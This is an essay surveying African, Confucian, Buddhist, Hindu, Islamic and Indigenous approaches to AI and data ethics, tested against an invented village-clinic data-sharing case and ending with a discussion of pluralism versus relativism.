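Barrett and colleagues complain that data ethicists from outside Africa disproportionately fail to engage with any African philosophy except Ubuntu. They don't give a count, but examples are easy to find. Even *AI4people*, a paper on the ethics of the Ga people of Ghana, places Ubuntu at the centre of the Ga outlook. It also draws ideas for governing AI from a more distinctive source, the blessing that Ga elders give when a family first brings a baby outdoors.

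Other African traditions would lead data ethics in different directions. The Yoruba idea of *iwa*, or character, resembles virtue ethics but emphasizes how a person's conduct affects the community. Igbo *omenala*, or custom, suggests that rules for data should fit a community's existing institutions. Akan philosophy, from what is now Ghana and Ivory Coast, has a developed account of decision-making. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu writes that elders talk until they agree instead of voting, and that a community can dismiss a chief who misbehaves.

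These traditions can conflict. *Omenala* favours existing customs, while the Afro-feminists in Barrett and colleagues' sample want to change customs that give men power over women. A developer who treated "African values" as a single list would miss this disagreement.

### The village clinic again

In the invented clinic case, 1,960 patients agreed to share their records, 40 refused and the council objected on everyone's behalf. Barrett and colleagues' framework gives the council a standing that it lacked under Bentham's and Kant's theories. Their sources define a community as people who share an identity and care about each other, so the village can have an interest in its records beyond the separate interests of the 2,000 patients. The clinic would therefore have to negotiate with the council as well as collect signatures.

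The council still does not automatically win. Barrett and colleagues say a consensus decision must be the dominant view of the group, serve the common good and fit the morals of the individuals involved. Sharing the records easily meets the first condition, since 98% of the patients support it, but the council disputes that it meets the second, and the 40 may dispute that it meets the third. The council's refusal fails the first condition. If the council has lost touch with the village, the Akan practice of correcting chiefs applies to it too.

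The framework recommends more talks and a written record of the disagreements, but it has no rule for when the clinic should stop talking. If the 30 early diagnoses were spread evenly over a year, each month of delay for discussion would mean 2.5 fewer of them.

Reciprocity concerns what the company owes in return. Suppose it uses the records to develop a diagnostic tool that earns it $1 million. A utilitarian would want the money to go wherever it did the most good, which might be a poorer village that contributed nothing. On Barrett and colleagues' account, the villagers have a claim because they contributed, and the company could meet it by paying for a nurse or providing the tool free.

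The framework also adds duties after a leak. The utilitarian's calculation included a 5% risk of a leak but did not cover what should happen afterward. Under the principle of mending harms, the company would have to explain what went wrong, compensate the patients and give the village power over what happened next, including whether to end the project. A utilitarian might recommend the same steps to prevent future leaks, and a Kantian might say that justice requires compensation, but both would be less likely to treat the village's damaged relationship with its clinic as a wrong in itself.

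*Beyond the Algorithm* points out that an AI system might correctly identify a patient's risk and recommend the standard therapy but ignore her family duties, her religion and whether she could keep to the treatment. In Ubuntu ethics, an accurate recommendation is only part of good care.

### Is Ubuntu too vague to use?

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that Ubuntu does not yet provide a clear or workable framework. Writers define it with vague words such as "solidarity" and "harmony", and variously call it a worldview, a doctrine and an ethic. Yilma asks how a developer is supposed to turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. It is also doubtful whether Ubuntu represents the whole continent. Metz himself uses "African ethics" for ideas common among the Black peoples south of the Sahara, which leaves out Egypt and its neighbours.

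Yilma then examined the national AI strategies that five countries had published in English by 2024:

- Mauritius (2018) called for a code of ethics but did not write one.
- Egypt's strategy of 2019 contained no ethical framework. A charter added in 2023 lists five principles similar to those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
- Ghana (2022) planned to distribute guidance from the OECD and UNESCO.
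- Benin (2023) listed "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity among its key concepts.
- Rwanda (2023) promised practical guidelines but did not refer to Ubuntu.

Yilma sees an indirect trace of Ubuntu only in Benin's list, which includes people, planet, prosperity and peace. Even this trace is doubtful, because those are four of the five headings in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development.

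Continental bodies mention Ubuntu more often. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights included it in a 2021 resolution on AI. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, says that future guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma argues that respecting a value is weaker than building an ethic on it, and that the strategy leaves others to define African AI ethics. This is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Yilma's conclusion that no national or continental initiative except Benin's refers to Ubuntu. Outside Africa, a member of the group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation says that the clause on interconnected societies was meant to include Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism.

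The charge of vagueness applies strongly to the maxim but less to Metz's principle, which is about as definite as Kant's humanity test. A developer can't apply "maximise well-being" either until someone decides how to measure well-being. Amugongo and colleagues respond to the charge with steps for each stage of a project. The steps are workable, but they only partly answer Yilma's criticism because many of them don't follow from Ubuntu in particular.

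Yilma also defines African perspectives as values unique to communities in Africa. Solidarity fails this demanding test because people elsewhere value it too. Solidarity could still pass Metz's looser test for regional labels, which requires only that a feature has long been more common in one region than elsewhere.

The strategies' failure to mention Ubuntu is evidence about policy more than about philosophy. Government ministries led the drafting of most of them and concentrated on economic benefits. Scholars find Kant's influence in the European Union's AI Act even though it doesn't mention him. The omission of Ubuntu is better evidence against the claim that African governments are demanding an AI ethic based on it, although five English-language documents can't settle that question for a continent of about 55 countries.

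### "The End of Ubuntu"

Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi made a more fundamental criticism in *The End of Ubuntu* (2013). They argued that Ubuntu suited small, close-knit communities, which have largely disappeared with industry and modern life. In their view, political elites in South Africa had revived Ubuntu for their own purposes, and it could no longer serve as an ethic for the country.

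Evidence of Ubuntu's influence in South Africa is mixed. Yilma notes that the interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu but the final one does not, and that attacks on African migrants are common in the country. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary says that South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission drew heavily on Ubuntu, and describes a proposal for a similar process in designing AI for Africa. But Yilma cites research by Christian Gade which found that the commission made no conscious attempt to use Ubuntu. Several judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court did appeal to Ubuntu when they abolished the death penalty in 1995.

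Metz replied in *Just the Beginning for Ubuntu* (2014) that scholars had only recently begun to study Ubuntu as a moral theory and that its political use was also just starting. He also argued that misuse by elites doesn't show that an ideal is false, since elites have misused freedom and equality too. People's frequent failure to live by an ideal doesn't show this either, just as the promises Europeans broke during Kant's lifetime didn't refute his ethics.

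The argument about modern life is harder to answer. Elders in a village of 2,000 can talk until everyone agrees, but a company can't do that with 50 million users. Metz's principle is easier to apply at that scale than the custom of seeking consensus, because a company can avoid deceiving or exploiting people it will never meet. But relying more on a general principle makes the theory less dependent on the village life that Matolino and Kwindingwi say has gone.

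### Dissenters

A community can also wrong its own members. If the council had wanted to share every record, the 40 patients who refused might have found a communal ethic threatening. According to Barrett and colleagues, African societies count neglecting one's obligations to the community as a harm, and use sanctions and even "mental rehabilitation" to correct people who cause harm. By this definition, a patient who kept her records private could be causing harm. Gwagwa and colleagues describe a version of Ubuntu in which individuals must subject themselves to their community to qualify as persons.

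Tanzania's history shows that the danger is real. President Julius Nyerere based his socialism on *ujamaa*, or familyhood, one of the ideas that Barrett and colleagues recommend for data ethics. His government at first encouraged people to move to communal villages, but in the 1970s it moved millions of them, often by force.

Barrett and colleagues cite sources that accuse some African governments of using cultural nationalism to suppress dissent, and in their framework they ask project teams to record dissenting opinions. A real consensus also protects dissenters better than a majority vote, since the last person to disagree can block the decision. In practice, however, the whole village may put pressure on that person, and women and young people may have no seat among the elders.

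Some philosophers build protection for individuals into the theory. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye defended a "moderate" communitarianism that recognises individual rights alongside duties to the community. Metz's principle protects the 40 because it requires cooperation to be voluntary, and taking their records by force or deceit would not respect their capacity to cooperate. The African Union's phrase about "collective community over individuality" offers them much less protection. If a government wrote Ubuntu into its rules for health data, it would have to specify which version it meant before the 40 could know whether their refusal counted.

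## Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu, Islamic and Indigenous proposals

Writers on AI and data have also drawn on Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu, Islamic and Indigenous thought. Most of their work is philosophical, but one engineer has trained a language model on Hindu principles, and a Māori organisation licenses its data on its own terms.

### Confucian roles and harmony

Like followers of Ubuntu, Confucians hold that people become good through their relationships, but Confucians give each relationship its own duties. A teacher owes a pupil patience and correction, and the pupil owes the teacher attention and respect. People learn these duties through *li*, the rituals and everyday courtesies that go with each role, and so develop *ren*, or humaneness.

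If people perform their roles well, they should achieve harmony, which is different from agreement. An ancient Chinese history, the *Zuozhuan*, compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances fish with vinegar, salt and plums. Adding water to water would give it no flavour. In the same passage, a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler approves.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has been developing a Confucian ethics of technology since 2012. He asks how a technology affects people's roles and their opportunities to practise them. One of his concerns is moral deskilling, in which people lose moral abilities because machines deal with others on their behalf.

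Suppose a robot feeds and bathes an elderly man, who is as comfortable as he was when his son did it. The son gains two free hours a day, so a utilitarian would probably approve. A Confucian would see a loss, because the son no longer practises caring for his father. Confucius said that people feed their dogs and horses too, so feeding one's parents is not enough without respect. A Confucian designer might have the robot lift the father and the son feed him.

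The main difficulty is that people in power can use appeals to harmony to silence others. China's leaders made "harmonious society" a slogan in the 2000s, and internet users began to call censored posts "harmonised". Hongladarom (2024), in *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, cites a Chinese AI guideline that lists "harmony" among its principles. If ten of 100 comments about a new dam were critical, a moderation system that deleted those ten would make the discussion look more harmonious.

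Confucians can condemn this in their own terms, since deleting the criticism is like taking the vinegar out of the soup. However, the minister in the *Zuozhuan* has a duty to object but no right to protection from punishment for doing so. The philosopher Joseph Chan therefore defends a version of Confucianism that includes rights as a fallback when relationships fail. Adding rights protects critics much better, but it also brings the theory closer to liberalism.

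### Buddhist views of suffering and the self

Buddhists aim to end suffering, which they trace to craving and to a mistaken view of reality that includes belief in a fixed self. In one dialogue, the monk Nagasena tells a king that "chariot" is only a convenient name for wheels, an axle and other parts in a certain arrangement. He says "Nagasena" is likewise a name for a changing collection of physical and mental parts.

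Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, proposes to base AI ethics on this view. He complains that AI guidelines list principles without a theory to explain them. He considers Kant's theory too abstract for Asian traditions, and utilitarianism too concerned with pleasure to account for a meaningful life. He starts instead from the premise that everyone wants to be happy and avoid suffering. He argues that suffering comes from misunderstanding reality and that, because all cultures share the same reality, an ethic rooted in it could be common ground.

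People from almost any culture could accept the first premise. They are much less likely to accept the Buddhist account of reality, which conflicts with Christian and Muslim belief in a soul. Hongladarom replies that the common ground need not use Buddhist terms, just as meditation apps often don't. But removing the doctrine as well as the terms leaves only a concern with happiness and suffering, which Bentham shared.

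The Buddhist contribution is more distinctive on privacy, the subject of a book that Hongladarom published in 2016. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, reports that he objects to a debate about privacy rights that takes a Western view of the self for granted. Privacy can be a useful convention that protects people from suffering, even if there is no fixed self for it to belong to. A chariot, similarly, can carry passengers and thieves can steal it, even if it is only a collection of parts.

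On this view, a company's motives matter as well as its users' consent. Suppose a betting app gets valid consent to record a man's habits, then sends him offers when he finds it hardest to resist. A lawyer who looked only for consent might find nothing wrong, but a Buddhist would object that the company is making money by feeding his craving.

*Privacy, the Individual and Genetic Information* (Hongladarom, 2009) is about genetic data, which doesn't fit the idea of a separate individual well anyway. A woman who publishes her genome also reveals a good deal about her sister. A regulator who asked whose data it was might consider only the first woman, but would consider both if the question were who might suffer.

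Scholars of Buddhism disagree about how far Buddhist ethics differs from consequentialism. Charles Goodman interprets it as consequentialist, while Damien Keown compares it to Aristotle's virtue ethics. The denial of the self can strengthen the case for adding up everyone's suffering. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva argued that suffering has no owner, so there is no reason to prevent one's own and ignore other people's. Rawls objected that utilitarians overlook the separateness of persons, but a Buddhist who doubts that persons are ultimately separate will find this objection less convincing.

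Buddhists differ from Bentham about what is good. A video app that kept people pleasantly occupied for six hours a day would score well on a simple measure of pleasure, but a Buddhist would count their growing craving against it. This difference separates Buddhism only from utilitarians who equate well-being with pleasure. Buddhists also give great weight to intention, so they can condemn a malicious act that did no harm. That separates Buddhism from consequentialism in general, unless bad intentions matter only because of the suffering they tend to cause.

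### Hindu duties that depend on context

The central moral idea of Hinduism is *dharma*, or right conduct. Hindu thinkers distinguish duties that everyone has (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*) from those that depend on a person's role, relationships and circumstances (*viśeṣa-dharma*). Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, gives the example of a doctor who believes in telling the truth but may lie to a patient to protect her from shock. Kant, by contrast, held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

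Varshney applies the distinction to alignment, the process of training a language model to behave as people want. He argues that companies act like colonial powers if they treat their own Western ethics as correct for everyone. Companies that keep their models closed also prevent other people from changing the models' values. And the companies state these values as explicit instructions, whereas Hindus often teach morality through stories.

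Varshney's alternative has four requirements. Developers must be able to tune a model to the norms of the people who will use it. Those people should supply the values and be able to express them in forms other than commands. The tuning must also be cheap. Varshney explains this last requirement with the story of Ekalavya, a tribal boy who becomes the world's best archer by practising in front of a statue of a royal teacher. The teacher then demands his right thumb as a fee, so Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. Similarly, a free model is of little use to a village that cannot afford the computers to adapt it.

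A technique called low-rank adaptation makes tuning cheaper. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A developer can train two thin tables instead, one 4,096 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,096, then multiply them and add the result to the original table. The thin tables have 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original.

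Varshney imagines a public library of such adapters, each representing the values of a community or setting. A controller would choose which to apply in each situation, so one model could soften bad news in one hospital and state it plainly in another. The controller would learn from rewards for choosing well. But Varshney acknowledges that no benchmarks exist for context-specific harms, and without them it is unclear who would decide on the rewards. *Alignment Studio* (2024), the technical companion paper, uses the example of a company chatbot that has to follow the company's code of conduct.

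The most serious difficulty is caste. Some Hindu legal texts, such as the *Manusmṛti*, assign duties by caste and sex. Varshney discusses this objection and cites the reply that Hindus today can separate their tradition from caste. Many have done so, but nothing in the design would stop a dominant caste from supplying an adapter that assigned Dalits a duty to accept a lower place. The common duties might set a limit, but particular duties can override them. In Varshney's account, for example, a soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill in battle.

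Varshney also writes that India had its own deontological, consequentialist and virtue-based schools, which Hindus debated long before colonial rule. This suggests that the usual theories are not exclusively Western. He describes an ideal that regards favouring one's own children as selfish. A robot that followed this ideal would not put family first, as Metz's principle requires.

### ArGen's experiment with dharma

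Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, tried to turn Hindu principles into training rewards and code. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give medical information according to three principles: *ahimsa*, *dharma* and helpfulness. *Ahimsa*, or non-harm, meant giving safe advice and sending people to a doctor when necessary. *Dharma* meant keeping to medical topics.

Google's Gemini model wrote about 6,000 questions for the training. For each question, the small model produced six answers, and Gemini scored them on the three principles. The training then made the better answers more likely. The reward for an answer was:

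reward = P × (weighted average of the three scores) + S

P is 1 if the answer keeps to medicine and 0 if it strays badly, and S is a penalty of up to −1 for serious violations. A safe, helpful answer that scored 0.9 on all three principles would earn 0.9. If it strayed badly, P would reduce the 0.9 to 0, and the penalty could lower the reward to −1. The formula therefore combines a sum to maximise with a rule that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh.

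Madan tested the model on 100 difficult questions. Gemini judged the answers, as did Anthropic's Claude, which had played no part in the training.

| Measure | Claude, before | Claude, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma score | 0.564 | 0.964 | 0.506 | 0.906 |
| Ahimsa score | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.755 | 0.902 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.595 | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.748 |
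| Answers that strayed | 34% | 4% | 33% | 4% |

Both judges' scores showed that the model had learned to keep to medicine. Helpfulness fell by 7.4% in Claude's scores and rose by 7.8% in Gemini's. On 25 further questions that Madan designed to trick the model, it strayed on 16%, down from 44%. The figures in the table are for the best of 15 saved versions of the model, but a typical version had nearly the same overall score.

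The experiment shows that training can keep a small model on one subject, but not that the model follows Hindu ethics, because "dharma" here meant little more than staying on topic. In one example, a user asks about a persistent cough and a phone plan, and the trained model declines to discuss the phone plan. A bank could want the same behaviour from its chatbot. A better test would use cases where duty and non-harm conflict, as they do in the *Bhagavad Gita* when the warrior Arjuna hesitates to fight his own relatives.

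Madan also gives two versions of the weights. In the first, safety counts for 40% of the average and dharma for 30%, because safety matters most in medicine. In the second, dharma counts for 40% and safety for 30%. The published totals match the second version, so keeping to the subject counted for more than avoiding harm. Claude's overall score for the model rose by 25%, but it would have risen by about 19% under the first version.

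Madan then removed each part of the system in turn. Removing the coded penalties hardly changed the dharma score, but using the penalties alone lowered it by 11% or 17%, depending on the judge. Most of the effect therefore came from Gemini's scores, which weakens the argument that people can inspect the model's ethics by reading its code.

No patients, doctors or Hindu scholars evaluated the answers. Madan, who grew up with these traditions in India, presents the system as a proof of concept and says a real one would need a community's help to define its principles. He suggests the method could also produce a Confucian tutor, by rewarding patience as *ren* and writing rules of politeness as *li*, though a school with no interest in Confucianism might want the same patient, polite tutor.

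### Maṣlaḥa in Islamic ethics

Muslim jurists start from revelation, but the sacred texts don't mention most modern problems. For these, jurists reason about *maṣlaḥa*, often translated as "public welfare". Elmahjub (2021), in *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse*, describes it as the good that God wills for humankind. Some scholars regard reasoning about *maṣlaḥa* as a form of utilitarianism.

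Elmahjub considers this view exaggerated. The jurist al-Ghazālī (died 1111) judged what is good by revelation and, as Elmahjub reads him, forbade killing or torturing the innocent even if it would produce the best results. By that rule, surgeons may not kill a dying patient to save five people with his organs. Al-Ghazālī did discuss an exception for attacking an enemy that uses captives as human shields, but only if the attack was necessary and certain to save the whole community. Modern scholars disagree even about how to classify a single school of theologians, the Muʿtazila. George Hourani found them close to Bentham, while Majid Fakhry called their theory "quasi-deontological".

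Elmahjub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) proposes maṣlaḥa as a guide for judging AI and accepts both welfare-based and duty-based interpretations of it. A Muslim could therefore argue for building AI infrastructure because it would bring the greatest benefit, or reject a system that violated a duty, whatever its benefits. In the earlier article, Elmahjub also wants Muslims to state their reasons in terms that other citizens can assess. For example, they could oppose euthanasia because every life has value in itself, instead of saying only that God forbids it.

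This makes the proposal unusually open to people of other beliefs, but it leaves some important choices unsettled. *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (Elmahjub and Qadir, 2023) applies Islamic ethics to self-driving cars. If a car can save its five passengers only by swerving into a pedestrian, the welfare-based interpretation favours swerving, but al-Ghazālī's prohibition seems to rule it out. An engineer who accepted both interpretations would still not know what to program.

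Medical ethicists who draw on Islamic law have a more definite procedure. The law traditionally protects five things: religion, life, intellect, family line and property. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* explains that life takes priority over property because people can replace lost property. Ethicists also ask whether each consequence is certain, assumed or doubtful. The paper uses this approach to argue that doctors in Saudi Arabia should tell dying patients the truth, whereas in Varshney's example the doctor may lie. Non-Western ethics therefore has no single answer to a question that a medical chatbot is likely to face.

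In *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub responds to a critic, Dr Raquib, who challenged his interpretation of maṣlaḥa itself. Islam has no central authority to settle such disputes. *Clinical Applications of the History of Medicine in Muslim-Majority Nations* describes schools of law that reason differently and dominate different regions.

Islamic guidance on fertility treatment depends on who interprets it. *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse* reports that Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, issued a *fatwa* (a religious opinion) in 1999 that allowed infertile couples to use donated embryos, eggs and sperm. Iran's parliament later passed a law on embryo donation. Most Sunni authorities prohibit all three kinds of donation. A company that wanted an "Islamic" chatbot to advise couples in both Tehran and Cairo would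 have to decide whose opinion to follow, or explain the disagreement to its users.

### Indigenous authority over data

Many Indigenous traditions extend moral relationships beyond living people to ancestors, descendants and the land. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) examines the ethics of the Māori of New Zealand and the Mapuche of Chile and Argentina alongside Ubuntu. She concludes that mainstream AI ethics largely lacks their relational values. The best-developed Indigenous proposals, however, are about who has authority over a people's data.

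In 1990, researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood samples from the Havasupai, a people who live in the Grand Canyon, for research on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and some of the results contradicted the Havasupai account of their own origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. The consent forms had been broad, but the individuals who signed them could not decide for the whole people whether outsiders should study their origins.

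The FAIR principles of 2016, the usual standard for sharing scientific data, are that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. A database can require permission and still count as accessible. But the Havasupai data could have met all four principles without the tribe having any say.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to complement FAIR:

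- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how they support the people it comes from, for example by training local staff.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should be the main concern at every stage, including future uses.

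Unlike FAIR, which describes properties of the data, CARE sets out what people owe one another. Under CARE, the scientists who wanted to study migration would have had to ask the tribe first. Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021), in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, propose similar control for communities in general, but acknowledge that a community's priorities may conflict with a member's wishes.

*Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a position paper edited by Jason Edward Lewis, applies related ideas to the design of AI. Its contributors came from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. They recommend that designers begin with the needs of a particular community and follow its protocols, meaning its customary rules for conducting relationships. They also argue that ethical design should cover a system's whole physical life, from mining the metals to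 disposing of the machines.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put control over data into practice. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud and collected about 310 hours of recordings from some 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It keeps the data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Others need permission to use the data, and their projects have to benefit Māori. Te Hiku turned down an American company that offered to pay for recordings.

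The licence has limits because a guardian can refuse to hand over its own archive but has much less power over recordings that people have already put online. For example, OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on internet audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori, and Te Hiku objected.

It can also be hard to say who speaks for a people. Māori belong to many *iwi* (tribes), and many live in cities far from their tribal lands. A broadcaster in the north has a good claim to look after the recordings its listeners made, but not to decide for every speaker of Māori. The Havasupai have an elected council, which makes the question easier, though members may still disagree with the council. Under CARE, each people chooses its own representatives, and the position paper warns designers that it is no substitute for a relationship with a particular community. This is reasonable, but a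 company could still pick the representative most likely to say yes.

### Two answers to the clinic case

In the invented clinic case, 1,960 patients have agreed to share their records, 40 have refused and the village council objects. The Islamic medical procedure and the CARE principles lead to different decisions.

Sharing the 1,960 records should catch about 29 serious illnesses early. This benefit is fairly certain and concerns life, which ranks above property. A leak would mainly harm reputation and money, and at a 5% risk that harm is doubtful. An ethicist using the Islamic procedure would therefore favour sharing these records. The council could change the result by showing that villagers would stay away from the clinic, since that would also endanger lives. For the 40, the answer depends on how maṣlaḥa is interpreted. Their records would add an average of 0.6 early diagnoses, which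 might be enough on the welfare-based interpretation but not if the clinic has a duty to keep their confidence.

Now suppose that the villagers are an Indigenous people and the council is their recognised government. Under CARE, the clinic may not share any records, including those of the 1,960, while the council refuses. Under Barrett and colleagues' African framework, the clinic could ask whether the council reflected the dominant view, but under CARE the village's own constitution determines whether 98% of the patients can overrule the council.

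CARE also requires collective benefit, so the council should consider what the village would lose by refusing. One solution would be to run the company's program on the clinic's computers, so that the records never left the village. The clinic could then catch the illnesses, and the council could set conditions for later uses. But the council would have to agree to this arrangement too.

### From theory to use

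Indigenous proposals have gone furthest towards practical use. Te Hiku's licence governs an archive, and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science refers to the CARE principles. Neither is evidence that most people who use Indigenous data follow these rules.

Developers have also built Islamic systems, though mostly to give information about Islam. *Implementing a Sharia Chatbot as a Consultation Medium for Questions About Islam* (2025) describes a chatbot that answers religious questions from a curated set of texts. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tests how much language models know about Islam. It covers only the Sunni tradition and discourages companies from using its scores to advertise a model as a religious authority. A model could do well on this test without using maṣlaḥa to decide anything. Islamic principles for using AI are still only proposals. For example, *Toward an Islamic Ethics and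 Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) derives a framework from Islamic jurisprudence. But the Iranian fatwa shows that such reasoning can quickly affect practice once an authority adopts it.

The Hindu proposals have reached the prototype stage. Madan trained a model, but on a thin version of dharma. When Varshney wrote, researchers had tested the kind of controller he wants in earlier AI systems, but not with language models.

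Confucian and Buddhist ideas have had less practical effect. "Harmony" appears in Chinese guidelines, where it could mean either bringing different elements into balance or censorship. Most people in Thailand are Buddhists, yet Hongladarom reports that the first principle in the Thai government's AI guideline is to make the country more economically competitive.

Indigenous proposals may be ahead partly because writing a licence is easier than building a machine that reasons morally. Te Hiku had to decide who could use its recordings and on what terms, and it could do that without teaching a computer what guardianship means.

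## Using several ethical traditions together

A company that offered one medical chatbot in Riyadh, Nairobi, Bangkok and Auckland could not satisfy every ethical tradition at once, but it would have three broad options. Universalists hold that some moral principles are valid for everyone, so they would have the company find them and apply them everywhere. Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a culture or some other background, so the company might give the chatbot a separate ethics for each country. Ethical pluralists hold that several traditions can be sound, and that they can share norms while justifying or applying them differently.

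*Culturally-attuned AI* proposes something close to the second option. AI systems would learn values from the community they work in instead of from a universal code, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they behave. Designers could use this technique without being relativists, for example to make a system polite. But the system would also learn the community's prejudices, since it would infer those from behavior too.

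"Pluralism" can also mean combining ethical theories. *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris and Dubljević, 2025) describes a shift in AI ethics from single theories to pluralist ones, such as "pluralistic deontology" and "augmented utilitarianism". Researchers could adopt both without using any African or Asian philosophy.

### Ess's pluralism

The philosopher Charles Ess proposed an influential form of pluralism between cultures in 2006. *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020) explains it with an example from Aristotle. An apple is healthy because it helps to produce health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. These meanings differ, but both relate to one thing, health (*pros hen* is Greek for "towards one"), unlike the two meanings of "bat", an animal and a piece of sports equipment, which have nothing in common.

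Ess thinks that "privacy", like "healthy", has different but related meanings. In Germany and the United States it is mainly a right of individuals, while in China and Thailand it has mainly protected families or groups. In *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, Ess reports that Western countries justify data protection by the needs of independent citizens in a democracy, whereas Thailand, China and Hong Kong justified it mainly by the needs of online trade.

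Ess goes further than what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same norm for different reasons. He allows the content of the norm to differ as well. He relies on *phronesis*, the practical wisdom that people develop through experience, to decide whether two practices are versions of one norm. He offers no other test, and he accepts that wise people will sometimes disagree.

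Ess also admits that some conflicts remain. American copyright law treats a work mainly as property, while European law puts the author first, and he considers this difference intractable. He also cites reports that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on individual privacy, which makes the contrast over privacy less stable than it looks.

### One rule, two readings

Suppose designers in two countries agree on a rule for a health app: nobody may disclose private medical information without permission. People in one country think the patient gives that permission, while people in the other think the family does.

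| Request | The patient decides | The family decides |
|---|---|---|
| An employer asks for a worker's records | Refuse | Refuse |
| A father asks for his adult daughter's records | Refuse | Allow |
| The daughter wants to publish her own diagnosis | Allow | Refuse unless the family agrees |

(The patient and her family have not agreed to the employer's request, and the daughter has not agreed to her father's.)

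The agreement keeps employers out in both countries, but it fails in the other two cases. Neither reading is stricter overall, because the family reading gives the daughter less protection from her father but gives her relatives more protection from her. Each country could follow its own reading until the daughter moved to the other country. The app would then have to give her father one answer or the other.

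### Why relativism would weaken the critics

Critics who say that AI ethics unjustly excludes other traditions need a standard of justice that applies to the people doing the excluding. Suppose a conference committee rejects every paper on Ubuntu, and the committee's own culture approves. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines moral relativism as the view that contexts such as culture determine whether a moral judgement is true. On this view, "the rejections are unjust" could be true for the critics and false for the committee. The critics could still condemn the committee by their own standards, or show that it had broken a promise to be inclusive, but they could not say that it was mistaken about justice.

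Ess points out that a relativist who denies that there are any universal norms can't also insist that everyone ought to be tolerant. This undermines one reason relativism can seem attractive, which is that it appears to require tolerance. A more careful relativist could recommend tolerance only to cultures that already value it, but would then have no grounds for criticizing an intolerant one.

Pluralists answer that some norms bind everyone, although people may apply them in different ways. If a fair hearing is one of these norms, one committee might provide it through anonymous review and another through open discussion. A committee that refused to read papers on Ubuntu would break the norm under either interpretation.

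This answer works only if the shared norm can be defended. Pak-Hang Wong, the Confucian ethicist, objects that Ess's pluralism leaves room for practices that are hard to defend, and that people sometimes have to take a stand against evils such as racism. Ess agrees, and says that he begins, like Kant, with human freedom. He therefore still relies on a universal principle to take such a stand, which will disappoint critics who hoped pluralism would make such principles unnecessary.

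*Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly recommends that AI developers rely on values that at least allow liberty and pluralism. This recommendation is not neutral between traditions, since some put collective stability or ideological purity above liberty.

### The case for common principles

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons for countries to cooperate. Countries could share the benefits of AI and their knowledge of its risks. Without cooperation, competition may lead them to invest too little in safety. Systems that cross borders, such as search engines and self-driving cars, also have to work under different countries' rules.

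ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues consider agreement between regions most important for military AI, which could escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene, and for systems built in one region and used in another. They would allow regional standards in areas such as health care, where cultures may weigh benefits and drawbacks differently. This division is sensible, but a health app built in one region and used in another falls into both groups.

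ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue that people can support the same rule for different reasons, as Buddhists and Western liberals support human rights despite disagreeing about the place of human beings in the universe. Wong objected in 2009 that such norms may be too "thin", with no moral content left. They reply that a norm is more robust if several traditions support it. The health app partly supports both sides, because its rule had enough content to stop the employer but not enough to answer the father.

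Progress toward common rules can be slow even where they matter most. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed to start developing rules for them, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

Human rights are the most developed set of common principles. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* argues that they already provide a legal framework, and that governments can add protections for particular contexts. Judges also have experience deciding whether fairness means treating people alike or differently. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, objects that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cannot replace ethics. The Declaration protects both privacy and free expression,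 for instance, so someone still has to choose between them when a user asks a chatbot about a politician's illness.

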